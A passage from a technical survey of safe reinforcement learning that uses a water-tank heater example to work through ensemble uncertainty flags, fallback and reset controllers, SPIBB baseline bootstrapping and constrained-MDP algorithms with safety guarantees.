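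The threshold has to change over time if the plant wears. *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a variant that re-estimates the percentile during operation. In the standard version with a 5% target and a learning rate of 0.01, each miss lowers the permitted failure rate by 0.0095 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so one miss offsets 19 successes. The average failure rate settles at the target even if the data drift. However, the method adapts by observing misses, and in the tank some of those misses would be accidents.

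### False alarms from equally good actions

Some ensembles vote for actions instead of comparing Q-values, for instance because the designer can't access the agents' Q-values. A split vote can reflect uncertainty about those values, but it can also occur when two actions are equally good. Suppose each of five critics rates Low and High within 0.02 of each other, with three rating one action higher and two the other. The vote is as divided as it can be, although the standard deviation of the Q-values is tiny and either action would do.

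Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, studied this in a 10 × 10 grid. Each agent had trained for a million steps to navigate around known obstacles to a goal. On the diagonals leading to the goal, a horizontal and a vertical move were equally good, so the votes split there even though the agents were well trained in that area.

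Their remedy was to subtract the uncertainty of a matching familiar scene. When an unknown obstacle appeared, they replaced it with a known one, measured how divided the votes were and took that amount away. They tuned both methods to have nearly the same rate of false alarms:

| Method | Missed hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate | 4.16% | – |
| Split votes | 0.39% | 11.5% |
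| Split votes minus the familiar scene | 0.25% | 11.2% |

With false alarms held equal, the subtraction removed over a third of the remaining misses. But it requires knowing which object is unfamiliar and what would fairly replace it, which is easy in a grid with one new obstacle and hard in a plant. A controller with access to the Q-values can avoid this by using their standard deviation, though false alarms from other causes remain. *BCPPO* (2026), which trains an ensemble of cost critics, notes that disagreement can come from too little data or unstable training, and that neither proves an action unsafe.

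### Symptoms of a broken signal

The most dangerous fault is for the critics to agree on a wrong value, as with Boost. An average over all pairs can hide this, so the designer should sort the test pairs by uncertainty and look for large errors in the tenth with the lowest uncertainty. The usual causes are shared targets, shared layers and a record that contains no accidents. If hiding the data for a well-known action also fails to increase the disagreement, the critics are probably too alike.

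Uncertainty should also fall as data accumulate. The designer can train the ensemble on 10, 40 and 160 tries of Low and check whether the disagreement roughly halves each time. If the outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.3, the disagreement should fall from about 0.09 to 0.05 and then 0.02. If it levels off at 0.07, a constant step size may be keeping the critics' estimates from settling. If the disagreement swings between saved versions of the critics while the data stay the same, as it might for Drain, the training is unstable and more tries of the action won't help.

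The third symptom is that the uncertainty estimate scales with the rewards. If the operator starts to count reward in cents instead of euros, every Q-value and every disagreement grows a hundredfold, and a fixed threshold flags nearly everything. The same thing happens more slowly when a policy improves and its returns grow. Random priors keep their original size, so after the switch to cents they would be a hundred times too small relative to the rewards, and untried actions would look safer than before. A quick test is to retrain with all rewards multiplied by ten. The ranking of the pairs by uncertainty should stay the same, and if it doesn't, the priors need rescaling along with the threshold.

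## Acting on a flag while the controller runs

When a flag marks a Q-value as unreliable, the controller must still act, often within a fraction of a second. It can drop the flagged action and take the best remaining one, follow a trusted baseline policy, hand over to a fallback controller, or abort the task and return to a known starting state.

A tank controller that relies on disagreement only after 14 tries flags every action in "warm" except Low, so it would choose Low and deliver less heat. If heater wear made Low unreliable too, the controller would have no action left to choose and would need one of the other responses.

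| Response | What it needs in order to be safe |
|---|---|
| Drop the action | At least one unflagged action within the cost limit |
| Copy a baseline policy | A baseline whose own risk is acceptable |
| Hand over to a fallback controller | A fallback that works from the present state |
| Abort and reset | A way back that is still open |

### A fallback that works from the present state

The tank's simplest fallback is to switch the heater off. Suppose the tank counts as overheated at 95 degrees, and the hot element warms the water by another 6 degrees after the heater is switched off. The fallback then works only below 89 degrees, so a correct flag at 92 comes too late. If Boost can add 4 degrees in one step, the controller has to refuse it from 85 degrees upwards, which is 10 degrees below the limit.

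When outcomes are random, the controller can make the same check with a cost critic that estimates the cost of taking an action once and then following the fallback policy instead of the learned one. If the estimate is within the limit, the controller can take the action and still hand over to the fallback at the next step. Because fallbacks run rarely, there is little data on how they perform in dangerous states, so this critic needs its own uncertainty check.

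Designers can collect such data on purpose. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trained recovery policies for several robots by starting each attempt from a randomised state that imitated a failure. Two of the three recovery policies stabilised their robots from these states with high probability. But a policy that is still learning can drive a robot into states the designer didn't include, such as lying face down. The success rate from the designer's states therefore overstates how well a recovery policy will work in use.

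*Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) used one controller to swing up a real pole on a cart and a second to balance it. The researchers trained several versions in simulation, but only one worked on the laboratory hardware. They first allowed the handover only in states where their analysis showed that the second controller could recover. This rule was too restrictive, because the cart still had plenty of room on its track. The experiment switched controllers based on the state rather than an uncertainty estimate, so it tested the handover but not a flag.

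Formal guarantees for switching usually assume that the fallback works. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that switches between a learned policy and a fallback by comparing critic values. The method requires a fallback that can already reach the goal. In the paper's experiments, only large critic errors lowered the return substantially. A tank operator who relied on such a guarantee would still have to show that switching the heater off works in time.

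### Copying a baseline where data are scarce

A plant usually has an existing policy, such as an operator's rules or an older controller. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, use it wherever the visit count is low. Their method, SPIBB, learns from a fixed dataset:

1. Count how often each pair of state and action appears in the data.
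2. Mark every pair with fewer than N visits as uncertain.
3. For uncertain pairs, copy the baseline's probability of taking the action.
4. In each state, give the remaining probability to the well-tried action with the highest Q-value.
5. Recompute the Q-values for the new policy, and repeat from step 4 until the policy stops changing.

In the tank, let the baseline's probabilities match the recorded counts and set N to 10:

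| Action | Visits | Baseline | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 400 | 49.3% | 98.6% |
| High | 9 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Boost | 2 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Drain | 400 | 49.3% | 0% |

The new policy replaces Drain with Low, because the data on both are good and Low earns more. It still takes Boost about once every 400 visits to "warm", as the baseline did. SPIBB therefore keeps the risks the baseline takes with rare actions. A variant may take rare actions less often than the baseline but never more often. This variant would also keep Boost, because Boost's estimated reward is higher than Low's.

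SPIBB needs the baseline's probabilities. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) covers the case where the agent must estimate them from the data, as in the tank example. The counts are also misleading if something important is hidden, such as scale on the heater. Simão, Suilen and Jansen (2023), in *Safe Policy Improvement for POMDPs via Finite-State Controllers*, give the policy a short memory and count visits to each combination of memory, observation and action, which divides the same data into smaller groups.

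The model-free version builds the baseline into the target:

y = r + γ Σ π_b(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′) + γ p max Q(s′,a′)

The sum is over the uncertain actions in the next state, the maximum is over the well-tried ones, and p is the baseline's total probability of taking a well-tried action. If the agent earns a reward of 1 and the tank stays warm, the ordinary Q-learning target is 7.3, mostly because of the uncertain estimate for Boost. The SPIBB target is 4.6, and Boost contributes less than 0.02 of it.

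Laroche and colleagues tested SPIBB on a 5 × 5 grid, training on 100,000 random datasets for each setting. Ordinary learning beat the baseline on average but sometimes produced terrible policies, even from large datasets, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice in the data. The worst 1% of runs with the SPIBB variant still did better than the baseline on average. When a random policy had collected the data, SPIBB was not completely safe with thresholds up to 10 and datasets of 20 attempts or fewer.

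On random tasks with 50 states and an already very good baseline, only the two versions of SPIBB, with a threshold of 10, avoided unsafe results in the worst 1% of runs. A neural-network version, which used a pseudo-count based on the distance to recorded states, steered a simulated helicopter. It beat the baseline on average with any threshold of at least 1, and in the worst 10% of runs with thresholds of at least 8. Ordinary deep Q-learning did much worse than the baseline.

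### The threshold in the theorem

SPIBB comes with a proof. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's value is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = (4V_max/(1−γ)) √( (2/N) ln(2SA·2^S/δ) ) − (estimated improvement)

V_max is the largest possible size of a return, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The estimated improvement is how much better the new policy performs in a model fitted to the data.

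Take a tank with 10 states and 4 actions, scale the rewards so that V_max = 1, and set γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05. The logarithm is ln(1,638,400) = 14.3, so the first term is 40√(28.6/N). Reducing it to 0.1 takes

N = 28.6 × (40/0.1)² ≈ 4.6 million

visits to each pair that the new policy may change. The experiments used thresholds of about 5 to 20. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, tuned the threshold for performance on two benchmarks and arrived at 7 and 10.

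At a threshold of 10, the first term is 68, but the values of two policies can differ by at most 2 when both lie between −1 and 1. If we ignore the estimated improvement, the theorem gives no useful guarantee until the threshold exceeds about 11,400. The evidence for a threshold of 10 is that it worked in these simulations, so an operator would have to test it on their own plant.

The bound is so loose because it covers the worst possible task, in which any action might lead to any state and errors add up over the whole future. *More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) tightens it by rewriting each random transition as a chain of two-way choices, which replaces 2^S in the logarithm with a much smaller number. For the tank, the paper's simpler formula still requires 4.0 million visits. Even if the logarithm were 1, it would require 320,000 visits, because most of the requirement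 comes from the factor (40/0.1)². For a task with 100 states and a discount of 0.95, the paper's improved bounds require over 10 million visits per pair. Wienhöft and colleagues call this infeasible and tune the threshold instead.

### Limiting the change instead of forbidding it

A hard threshold treats nine visits and none alike. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, instead give each state an error budget ε:

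Σ e(s,a) |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

Here e(s,a) is an error bar that shrinks as 1/√n, so changing the probability of a poorly known action uses up the budget faster. With e = 1/√n and a budget of 0.05, the tank's policy could move all of Drain's 49% probability to Low, but only 13 percentage points of it to High or 6.6 to Boost.

This method, Soft-SPIBB, did better than SPIBB in experiments, but Scholl and colleagues showed that one of its two safety theorems rests on a false assumption. The theorem assumes that the average uncertainty at the next step is less than 1/γ times the present uncertainty. If an action with 400 visits leads equally often to two states, each state has about 200 visits, so the uncertainty there is √2 ≈ 1.41 times as large. With γ = 0.9, the assumption requires a factor below 1.11. The other theorem covers only policies that look at least as good as the baseline in every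 state, and the algorithms did not ensure this condition.

Scholl and colleagues added that requirement, using average recorded returns, and proved that the loss is at most ε/(1−γ) if the recorded returns are independent and returns are no larger than 1 in size. To keep the tank's loss below 0.1 with 95% confidence, ε must be 0.01 and the error bar for 400 visits is 0.19. The policy could then move only 2.6 percentage points of probability from Drain to Low, even after 400 trials of each. A different version of Soft-SPIBB, which has no proof, performed best of all the SPIBB-type methods in their experiments.

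They also tested methods that subtract uncertainty from the Q-value without restricting the policy. One of these methods could still choose actions that never appeared in the data, and it improved greatly when such actions were given zero probability wherever possible. A designer who uses an uncertainty penalty should therefore also ban untried actions.

### Rejecting actions on the road

At an intersection, the simulated car of Hoel and colleagues can go first, give way or follow one of up to four other cars. It rejects any action whose coefficient of variation, the ratio of disagreement to mean Q-value, exceeds 0.2, and takes the remaining action with the highest mean Q-value. If none remains, it falls back on giving way, with the braking limit raised from 5 to 10 metres per second squared. At a speed of 10 metres per second, this shortens the stopping distance from about 10 metres to 5,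 so the fallback still works when the car is closer to the intersection.

In 100 test drives like those in training, the trained agent still collided occasionally, and the criterion prevented every collision. In one collision, the agent braked too late, but the critics' disagreement had risen well before the crash. When the other cars drove faster than in training, the criterion prevented most collisions.

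No collisions in 100 drives is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. The threshold also came from test drives of this kind. The other cars drove only on the crossing road, so none was behind the agent's car when it braked hard. The collision figures therefore don't include rear-end collisions, the main danger of a false alarm.

The ratio itself is a problem for rewards as well as for costs. The car earns 1 for reaching its goal and −1 for a collision, so mean Q-values can be close to zero. The table applies the criterion to four possible cases:

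| Mean Q-value | Disagreement | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.17 | Accepted |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.30 | Rejected |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.00 | Rejected |
| −0.50 | 0.40 | −0.80 | Accepted |

The criterion rejects the two actions for which the critics' estimates differ least. It accepts the last action in the list because its mean is negative, which makes the ratio negative and therefore below any positive threshold. If the critics predicted a collision for every action, every ratio would be negative and the fallback would never start. Taking the absolute value of the mean prevents negative ratios, but the ratio can still become very large when the mean is near zero. Dividing the disagreement by the fixed range of possible returns avoids both problems.

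### Aborting while the way back is open

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies together, one to perform the task and one to return the system to its starting state. Before each action, the reset policy's critics estimate a Q-value for how well that policy could still return the system afterwards. If the Q-value is below a minimum, the agent doesn't take the action and the reset policy takes over immediately.

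The order of these steps matters because the previous action passed the critics' check, which means they predicted that the reset policy would succeed from the agent's current state. As long as the critics are accurate, the agent always stops before taking an action it can't recover from. If the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the Q-value is roughly the probability of a successful reset, so with a minimum of 0.4, the agent aborts when that probability falls below 40%.

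A controller with an ensemble of reset critics can use one of three rules to decide whether to abort. Under the optimistic rule, it aborts only if every estimate is below the minimum. Under the mean rule, it aborts if the average estimate is below the minimum, and under the pessimistic rule, it aborts if any estimate is. With the tank's cost estimates, even the pessimistic rule would allow Boost.

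In a grid with traps, raising the minimum from 0 to 0.4 reduced manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. In a simulated puck-pushing task, the agent reached the same reward as ordinary training with half the manual resets. A running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many manual resets and ended with a higher reward, because it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

The three voting rules gave similar results in the robot tasks, but in the grid, agents using the mean or pessimistic rule failed to explore when the minimum was high. Using an ensemble mattered more than the choice of rule, since an agent with a single reset critic failed to learn the pushing task and still needed many manual resets. All these experiments were simulations, and Eysenbach and colleagues point out that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. A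 controller for the tank might therefore overheat it before learning not to.

### Handing over to a default policy

*Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) compares three triggers for switching from a learned policy to a fallback. The learned policy, Pensieve, chooses the resolution for each few-second chunk of streamed video, and the fallback is a simple rule based on how much video the player has stored. The first trigger detects network conditions unlike those in training. The second measures disagreement among five separately trained policies, and the third measures disagreement among five critics of a single policy. Before measuring disagreement in either ensemble, the system discards the two outputs furthest from the average.

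They set the thresholds so that all three triggers gave the same score on familiar networks. This score was between the fallback's and the unaided learned policy's, and false alarms caused the loss compared with the learned policy. They then tested 30 combinations of different training and test networks. Unaided, Pensieve usually did worse than the simple rule and sometimes worse than random choices.

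All three triggers improved the controller's average and worst results. Detecting unfamiliar conditions gave the best average and the best worst case, while disagreement between critics gave the highest single score. Disagreement between policies was clearly the worst trigger, averaging below random choices. Rotman and colleagues suspect that separately trained policies can differ even when all of them are good, so they had to set a loose threshold for disagreement.

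Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2025), in *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a fallback that imitates the recorded behaviour. At each step their controller keeps the learned policy's action a only if

Q_med(s,a) − f·u(s,a) ≥ Q_med(s,b)

where b is the imitator's action, Q_med is the median of ten critics and u is their disagreement. The factor f is larger when the returns in the dataset vary little, because such data tend to cover a narrow range of behaviour. Normalised scores on four simulated robot datasets show how much depends on the critics:

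| Dataset | Learned policy | Imitator | Switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running, expert data | 75.5 | 92.6 | 94.7 |
| Walking, expert data | 26.7 | 108.2 | 105.4 |
| Hopping, expert data | 5.3 | 110.6 | 37.8 |
| Large maze, diverse data | 0 | 0 | 49.7 |

In the maze, neither policy reached the goal alone, but switching between them succeeded about half the time. On the hopping data, the imitator was excellent, but the controller often failed to use it. Neggatu and colleagues found that the narrow dataset had made the critics overconfident outside the data. This is the same problem the tank had with Boost, on a larger scale. A better fallback would not have solved it, but a minimum visit count might have, because the count doesn't depend on the critics.

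*RESETTLE* (2026) applies the idea to robot policies that have no critics. It samples two action proposals from the same policy and starts a recovery controller when they differ by more than a threshold taken from five training runs. It also discards any actions left over from the rejected proposal, a sensible rule for any controller that plans several steps ahead. The paper describes the difference as a proxy for uncertainty, not a test of whether the action will fail.

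### The price of a false alarm and of a miss

A false alarm gives up a good action, and a miss lets a bad one through. If p is the chance that an estimate is badly wrong, handing over costs (1 − p)F on average and carrying on costs pM, where F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Handing over is the better choice when

p > F/(F + M)

In the tank, replacing High with Low once loses 5.5 − 4.0 = 1.5 units of reward. If a miss loses 30 units, the controller should hand over when p exceeds 4.8%, and if it loses 300, when p exceeds 0.5%. The designer has to estimate p from the share of bad estimates in a test set at each level of disagreement, because disagreement is not a probability.

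Take the earlier example of 10,000 decisions, in which the original flag catches 150 of the 200 bad estimates and wrongly marks 980 good ones. Suppose a lower threshold would catch 180 bad estimates and wrongly mark 1,960 good ones. The total losses are:

| Rule | A miss costs 30 | A miss costs 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| Original flag | 2,970 | 16,470 |
| Lower threshold | 3,540 | 8,940 |
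| Always use the fallback | 14,700 | 14,700 |

The best threshold depends on the penalty for an accident. When the penalty for a miss is 300, using the original flag is worse than never using the learned policy. The table is also based on the assumption that the fallback is harmless. If switching to it can cause an accident, as hard braking in traffic can, F may be as large as M, and a low threshold becomes dangerous.

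### Switching back and forth

Near the threshold, a controller can alternate between its two policies. High heats the tank until the flag goes up, the fallback cools the water until the flag clears, and High starts again. This switching may cause a failure even if each policy works alone. According to the laboratory study of the swinging pole, poorly designed switching can cause rapid oscillation, which wears out the motor and can destabilise the system.

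Rotman and colleagues reduce needless switching by requiring several flags in a row, three for the trigger that detects unfamiliar conditions. If successive flags were independent, this requirement would cut a 10% false alarm rate to 0.1%, but with a flag that catches 75% of bad estimates, it would catch only 42% within the first three steps. Successive states are similar, however, so both false alarms and misses tend to persist. The delay is acceptable in video streaming, where each decision covers about four seconds and a mistake means a stalled picture, but the tank could overheat while the controller waited for the third flag.

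A safer design switches to the fallback at the first flag and delays only the return. For example, the tank's controller could switch when disagreement exceeds 0.08 and return only after disagreement has stayed below 0.05 for 20 steps. The waiting time and the gap between the two thresholds both prevent rapid alternation, and returning late loses reward instead of causing an accident.

Switching also changes which policy the critics should evaluate. They normally assume that the learned policy will choose every later action, but the system follows a mixture of that policy and the fallback. Drain's uncertainty comes almost entirely from the learned policy's next action, High in the nearly empty tank. If the controller flags High there and falls back to Low, the relevant data are the 396 records in which the older policy did just that. The uncertainty Bellman equation then gives Drain a width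 of

√(1/400 + 0.9²/396) = 0.07

instead of 0.45. Evaluating the combined controller can therefore clear a flag without any new data, provided that the controller always uses the fallback at that point.

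## Keeping within a cost limit with visit counts: what can be proved

An agent can't learn whether an action is safe without trying it, and it can't justify the try without knowing that the action is safe. In the tank, High's estimated cost of 0.14 plus its count width comes to 0.473 after nine tries. A cautious agent rejects High until the sum falls below the limit of 0.2:

0.14 + 1/√n < 0.2, so n > (1/0.06)² = 277.8

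High therefore needs 278 tries. But an agent that rejects High never makes another try, so the count stays at nine forever.

The way out is to apply the limit to the policy's expected cost, as the formal problem does, instead of to each action. Suppose the operator knows a safe policy with a cost of 0.05, which leaves 0.15 of the limit unused. If the agent takes High in a share p of episodes and follows the safe policy in the rest, then even at its pessimistic cost High is acceptable as long as

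0.473p + 0.05(1 − p) ≤ 0.2, so p ≤ 0.15/0.423 = 35%

The same calculation works for less familiar actions, because a cost of immediate overheating can't exceed 1:

| Action | Visits | Pessimistic cost | Largest share of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 9 | 0.473 | 35% |
| Boost | 2 | 0.757 | 21% |
| An untried action | 0 | 1 | 16% |

Boost's true cost is 0.40, but an agent that takes it in 21% of episodes has an expected cost of only 0.12 and soon learns from those episodes that Boost is dangerous. The actions share the unused 0.15, so the agent can't explore both High and Boost as often as it could explore either one alone.

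Each try of High narrows its width and raises the permitted share. The agent would need about 345 episodes to make the 269 missing tries. If High's true cost is 0.14, the tank would overheat about 41 times in those episodes. That is 12% of episodes, which is within the limit, so the tank can overheat even when "zero violation" has been proved.

These figures are based on simplifying assumptions: one choice decides the whole cost of an episode, the estimate for High stays at 0.14, and the width is 1/√n, without the larger factors that a proof requires.

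### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, built an algorithm on this idea, called OptPess-LP. The task runs in K episodes of H steps without discounting, with S states and A actions. The agent knows a safe policy and its cost c₀, which is strictly below the limit d. From its records it learns a model of the rewards, the costs and the probabilities of the next state. Its basic width is β = √(Z/n), where n counts visits at one step of the episode and Z = ln(16S²AHK/δ). Before each episode the agent does the following:

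1. Add a multiple of β to every estimated reward.
2. Add (1 + HS)β to every estimated cost.
3. Compute the safe policy's total cost in the learned model, using the raised costs. If it is at least (d + c₀)/2, run the safe policy.
4. Otherwise, consider every policy whose total raised cost is at most d, and run the one with the highest total raised reward.

The 1 in the factor 1 + HS covers the error in the cost. The HS covers the error in the learned transitions, since each of the S probabilities can be off by β and multiplies a later cost of up to H. With both terms, a policy's raised cost is at least its true cost, so any policy that passes step 4 is safe.

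Step 3 decides when the agent may leave the safe policy. Waiting until the safe policy's raised cost falls below the halfway point leaves enough slack for step 4 to have other policies to choose from. The best policy may still be excluded because its own raised cost is too high. OptPess-LP compensates with a reward bonus that grows as 1/(d − c₀). The bonus is large enough that some permitted mixture of the safe policy and the best policy has an estimated reward at least as high as the best policy's true reward, so the agent still has an incentive to explore.

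With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent runs meets the limit, in every episode. The regret is at most of the order of

(H³/(d − c₀)) √(S³AK)

up to logarithmic factors and a term that hardly depends on K. A safe policy close to the limit makes learning slow, since it leaves little room for tries.

The constants are far too large for a plant. One example is a tank with ten temperature bands, four actions, H = 10, d = 0.2 and c₀ = 0.05, with ten billion episodes planned at 95% confidence. The agent can leave the safe policy only when the ten additions to its cost total less than 0.075. Each addition is 101√(37.1/n), so n has to reach about 6.7 billion. This takes about 6.7 billion episodes even if the safe policy visits the same ten state-action pairs in every episode.

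### Triple-Q, the model-free counterpart

*A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Liu and Ying, 2021) introduced Triple-Q, an algorithm that does not use a model. It keeps one table of Q-values for reward, a second table C for utility, and a number Z that acts as a Lagrange multiplier. The limit is stated as a minimum utility instead of a maximum cost. For example, if each step without overheating earns a utility of 1, a limit of 0.2 on total cost over ten steps becomes a minimum total utility ρ of 9.8.

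At each step the agent takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) + (Z/η)C(s,a). It then adds 1 to the count n and updates both tables:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [ r + Q(s′,a′) + b ]

C(s,a) ← (1 − α) C(s,a) + α [ g + C(s′,a′) + b ]

Here g is the utility of the step and a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. The step size and the bonus both depend on the count:

α = (χ+1)/(χ+n) and b = ¼ √( H²ι(χ+1)/(χ+n) )

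where ι is a logarithmic factor and χ = η = K^0.2. After every K^0.6 episodes, the algorithm adjusts the multiplier,

Z ← max( 0, Z + ρ + ε − average estimated utility )

and resets the counts to zero. The reset is necessary because a new multiplier changes the agent's later choices, and with them the correct Q-values. In a run of a million episodes, the counts would start again about every 4,000.

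The bonus b raises the utility estimates as well as the reward estimates, which makes little-tried actions look safer than they are. Every utility entry also starts at H, the value of a perfectly safe action. All the caution comes from ε, a margin that makes the multiplier respond as though the minimum were higher. An agent can learn this way, but using its C-values to check whether a single action is safe would be dangerous. *Sample Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis by Kuang (2020), likewise subtracts the bonus from the cost estimate so that uncertain actions stay available. With a width of 0.71, Boost's estimated cost of 0.05 would become zero. A designer who uses either update for a safety check has to reverse the sign of the bonus.

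Triple-Q's guarantee is also weaker than that of OptPess-LP. Its regret bound grows as K^0.8 instead of √K. Zero violation refers to the total over all K episodes, so a very safe episode can offset an unsafe one. The theorem also applies only when K is large enough, which means more than 10⁶⁰ episodes for the ten-band tank with a margin of 0.15 between the safest policy and the limit.

### Violations that cancel

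*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) distinguishes two ways of adding up violations. Let x_k be the expected cost of the policy in episode k minus the limit. The signed total is Σ x_k, in which episodes below the limit cancel out episodes above it. The total without cancelling is Σ max(x_k, 0).

Suppose the tank's agent alternates between policies with costs of 0.35 and 0.05. After 1,000 episodes the signed total is zero, though half the episodes exceeded the limit by 0.15 and the total without cancelling is 75. Müller, Alatur and colleagues point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) that such alternation can happen in practice, because Lagrange multipliers tend to oscillate. They shrink the multiplier a little at every update and reward the policy for staying random, and they proved that the total without cancelling then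 grows more slowly than K. In small simulated tasks, versions without these changes did not achieve this slower growth.

| Algorithm | What the proof limits | Needs a known safe policy |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | x_k ≤ 0 in every episode | Yes |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | max(0, Σ x_k) stays below a constant | No, only its cost |
| OptCMDP | Σ max(x_k, 0) grows as √K | No |
| Triple-Q | Σ x_k ≤ 0 for very large K | No |

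OptPess-PrimalDual, a second algorithm by Liu and colleagues, is optimistic about both reward and cost, but it tightens the cost limit by a margin that shrinks over time. It may break the limit in early episodes. Its total violation is bounded, but this total lets episodes under the limit cancel out episodes over it. OptCMDP, by Efroni and colleagues, is also optimistic about both reward and cost but uses no margin, so its violations keep accumulating.

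*Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023) describes a model-free algorithm that runs several policies in rotation, so some episodes may exceed the limit and others fall below it. A modified version draws one of these policies at random before each episode. Every episode then has the same expected cost, a weighted average over the policies. The total excess cost grows only as √K log K, even when episodes below the limit aren't allowed to offset those above it. The tank may behave much as before, since the individual policies are just as risky, but the proof now treats the random draw as part of the policy.

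### Results from 2026

In October 2026, Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, extended the guarantee for every episode to agents with several goals, such as delivering heat and saving electricity. Their model-based agent proposes a new policy and computes its pessimistic cost c⁺. It then runs the known safe policy instead with probability

ψ = (c⁺ − d)/(c⁺ − c₀)

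whenever c⁺ exceeds d. For High this gives 65%, which leaves the 35% calculated above.

The agent draws one of the two policies at the start of an episode and follows it to the end. The proof applies the limit to the mixture of the two, so the policy drawn can itself exceed the limit. This is clearest in the first episode, when the proposed policy chooses actions uniformly at random. If the limit covers one step, the tank's agent follows the safe policy with 84% probability and otherwise picks heater settings at random. This satisfies the theorem, because the average cost would be 0.2 even if the random settings always caused overheating. A 16% chance of random settings may be acceptable if overheating trips a breaker, but hardly if it bursts the tank.

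Li and colleagues also cover a safe policy whose cost is unknown. The agent runs it until the estimate is precise enough, which takes at most

1 + 8m² ln(4T/δ)/(d − c₀)²

episodes for one limit, where T is the planned number of episodes and m is the largest possible cost. With a million episodes and 95% confidence, the tank needs up to about 6,500 for a limit on one step (m = 1) and 650,000 for a limit on ten steps together (m = 10). The agent violates nothing during this phase because it runs only the safe policy. OptPess-LP already had a similar extension in 2021. If the agent knows no safe policy at all, it has to search for one, and the 2026 algorithm keeps the total violation below a constant without cancelling.

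A separate question is how many episodes an agent needs before it can return a good policy. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, give two answers, up to constants and logarithms:

| Requirement on the returned policy | Episodes | Tank, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward within ε of the best, cost at most d + ε | SAH³/ε² | 4 million |
| Reward within ε of the best, cost at most d | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) | 18 billion |

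Here ζ is the gap between the limit and the lowest cost any policy can achieve, which is 0.15 in the tank. The first figure matches the lower bound for learning without a constraint, so with a small tolerance ε, the constraint adds almost no episodes. But ε applies to cost as well as reward, and with ε = 0.1 the returned policy could have a cost of 0.3. Reducing ε to 0.02 takes 25 times as many episodes. Neither figure guarantees safety during training, because the algorithm explores with optimistic cost estimates.

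### Safe-Support Q-learning

Instead of measuring risk, an agent can stay inside a region that someone has already declared safe. Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, published such a method in April 2026. A behaviour policy, taken from an existing controller or learned from safe recordings, collects all the data. It needn't be good, but it must vary its actions enough to teach the agent something. The Q-learning target becomes

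y = r + γλ ln Σ π̃(a′|s′) exp( Q(s′,a′)/λ )

where π̃ is the behaviour policy with a small probability added to every action, and λ sets how freely the agent may depart from it. A high Q-value contributes little to the target if the behaviour policy rarely takes the action.

Suppose the tank's behaviour policy takes Low 70% of the time and High 30%, and the smoothing gives Boost and Drain 1% each. With λ = 1, the original Q-values and a reward of 1, the target is 5.3, compared with 7.3 for ordinary Q-learning.

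The finished policy chooses each action in proportion to π̃ exp(Q/λ), and here it would take Boost 9% of the time, although the behaviour policy never did. A Q-table that starts at zero avoids this because Boost's value would stay at zero, but a neural network may well extrapolate a value of 7.0 for Boost. The data collection stays inside the safe region, but the method comes with no proof that the finished policy does.

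In the grid game FrozenLake, the method learned faster and more consistently than ordinary Q-learning from the same behaviour policy. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, its Q-values closely matched simulated returns in four of six settings. In the other two it scored poorly and its Q-values were inaccurate, which Lim and colleagues attribute to a badly estimated behaviour policy. They also state that they assume the region is safe and don't prove it. The method has no cost critic and no visit count, so it can't detect a hazard inside the declared region, or a better action just outside it that would have been safe.

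### Which assumptions fail in continuous control

The proofs for OptPess-LP and Triple-Q require a finite set of states that the agent revisits, which exact sensor readings don't provide. Dividing the tank's temperature, level and flow into 100 intervals each makes visit counts useful again, but creates a million states. With four actions and ten steps, the linear program that OptPess-LP solves before each episode would have about 40 million variables, and most state-action pairs would have no visits.

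In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) replace the counts with widths in a feature space, so the computation no longer depends on the number of states. Their agent runs the safe policy only while it is too uncertain about that policy's cost. In the one-step version of the problem, they prove the number of rounds that use the safe policy grows only with the logarithm of K. Every policy the agent runs still meets the limit with high probability. The proof requires rewards, costs and transitions that are linear in features the designer already knows. Water that starts to boil between High and Boost breaks that assumption. The set of actions must also be finite, which rules out a heater with a continuous power setting unless the designer divides it into steps.

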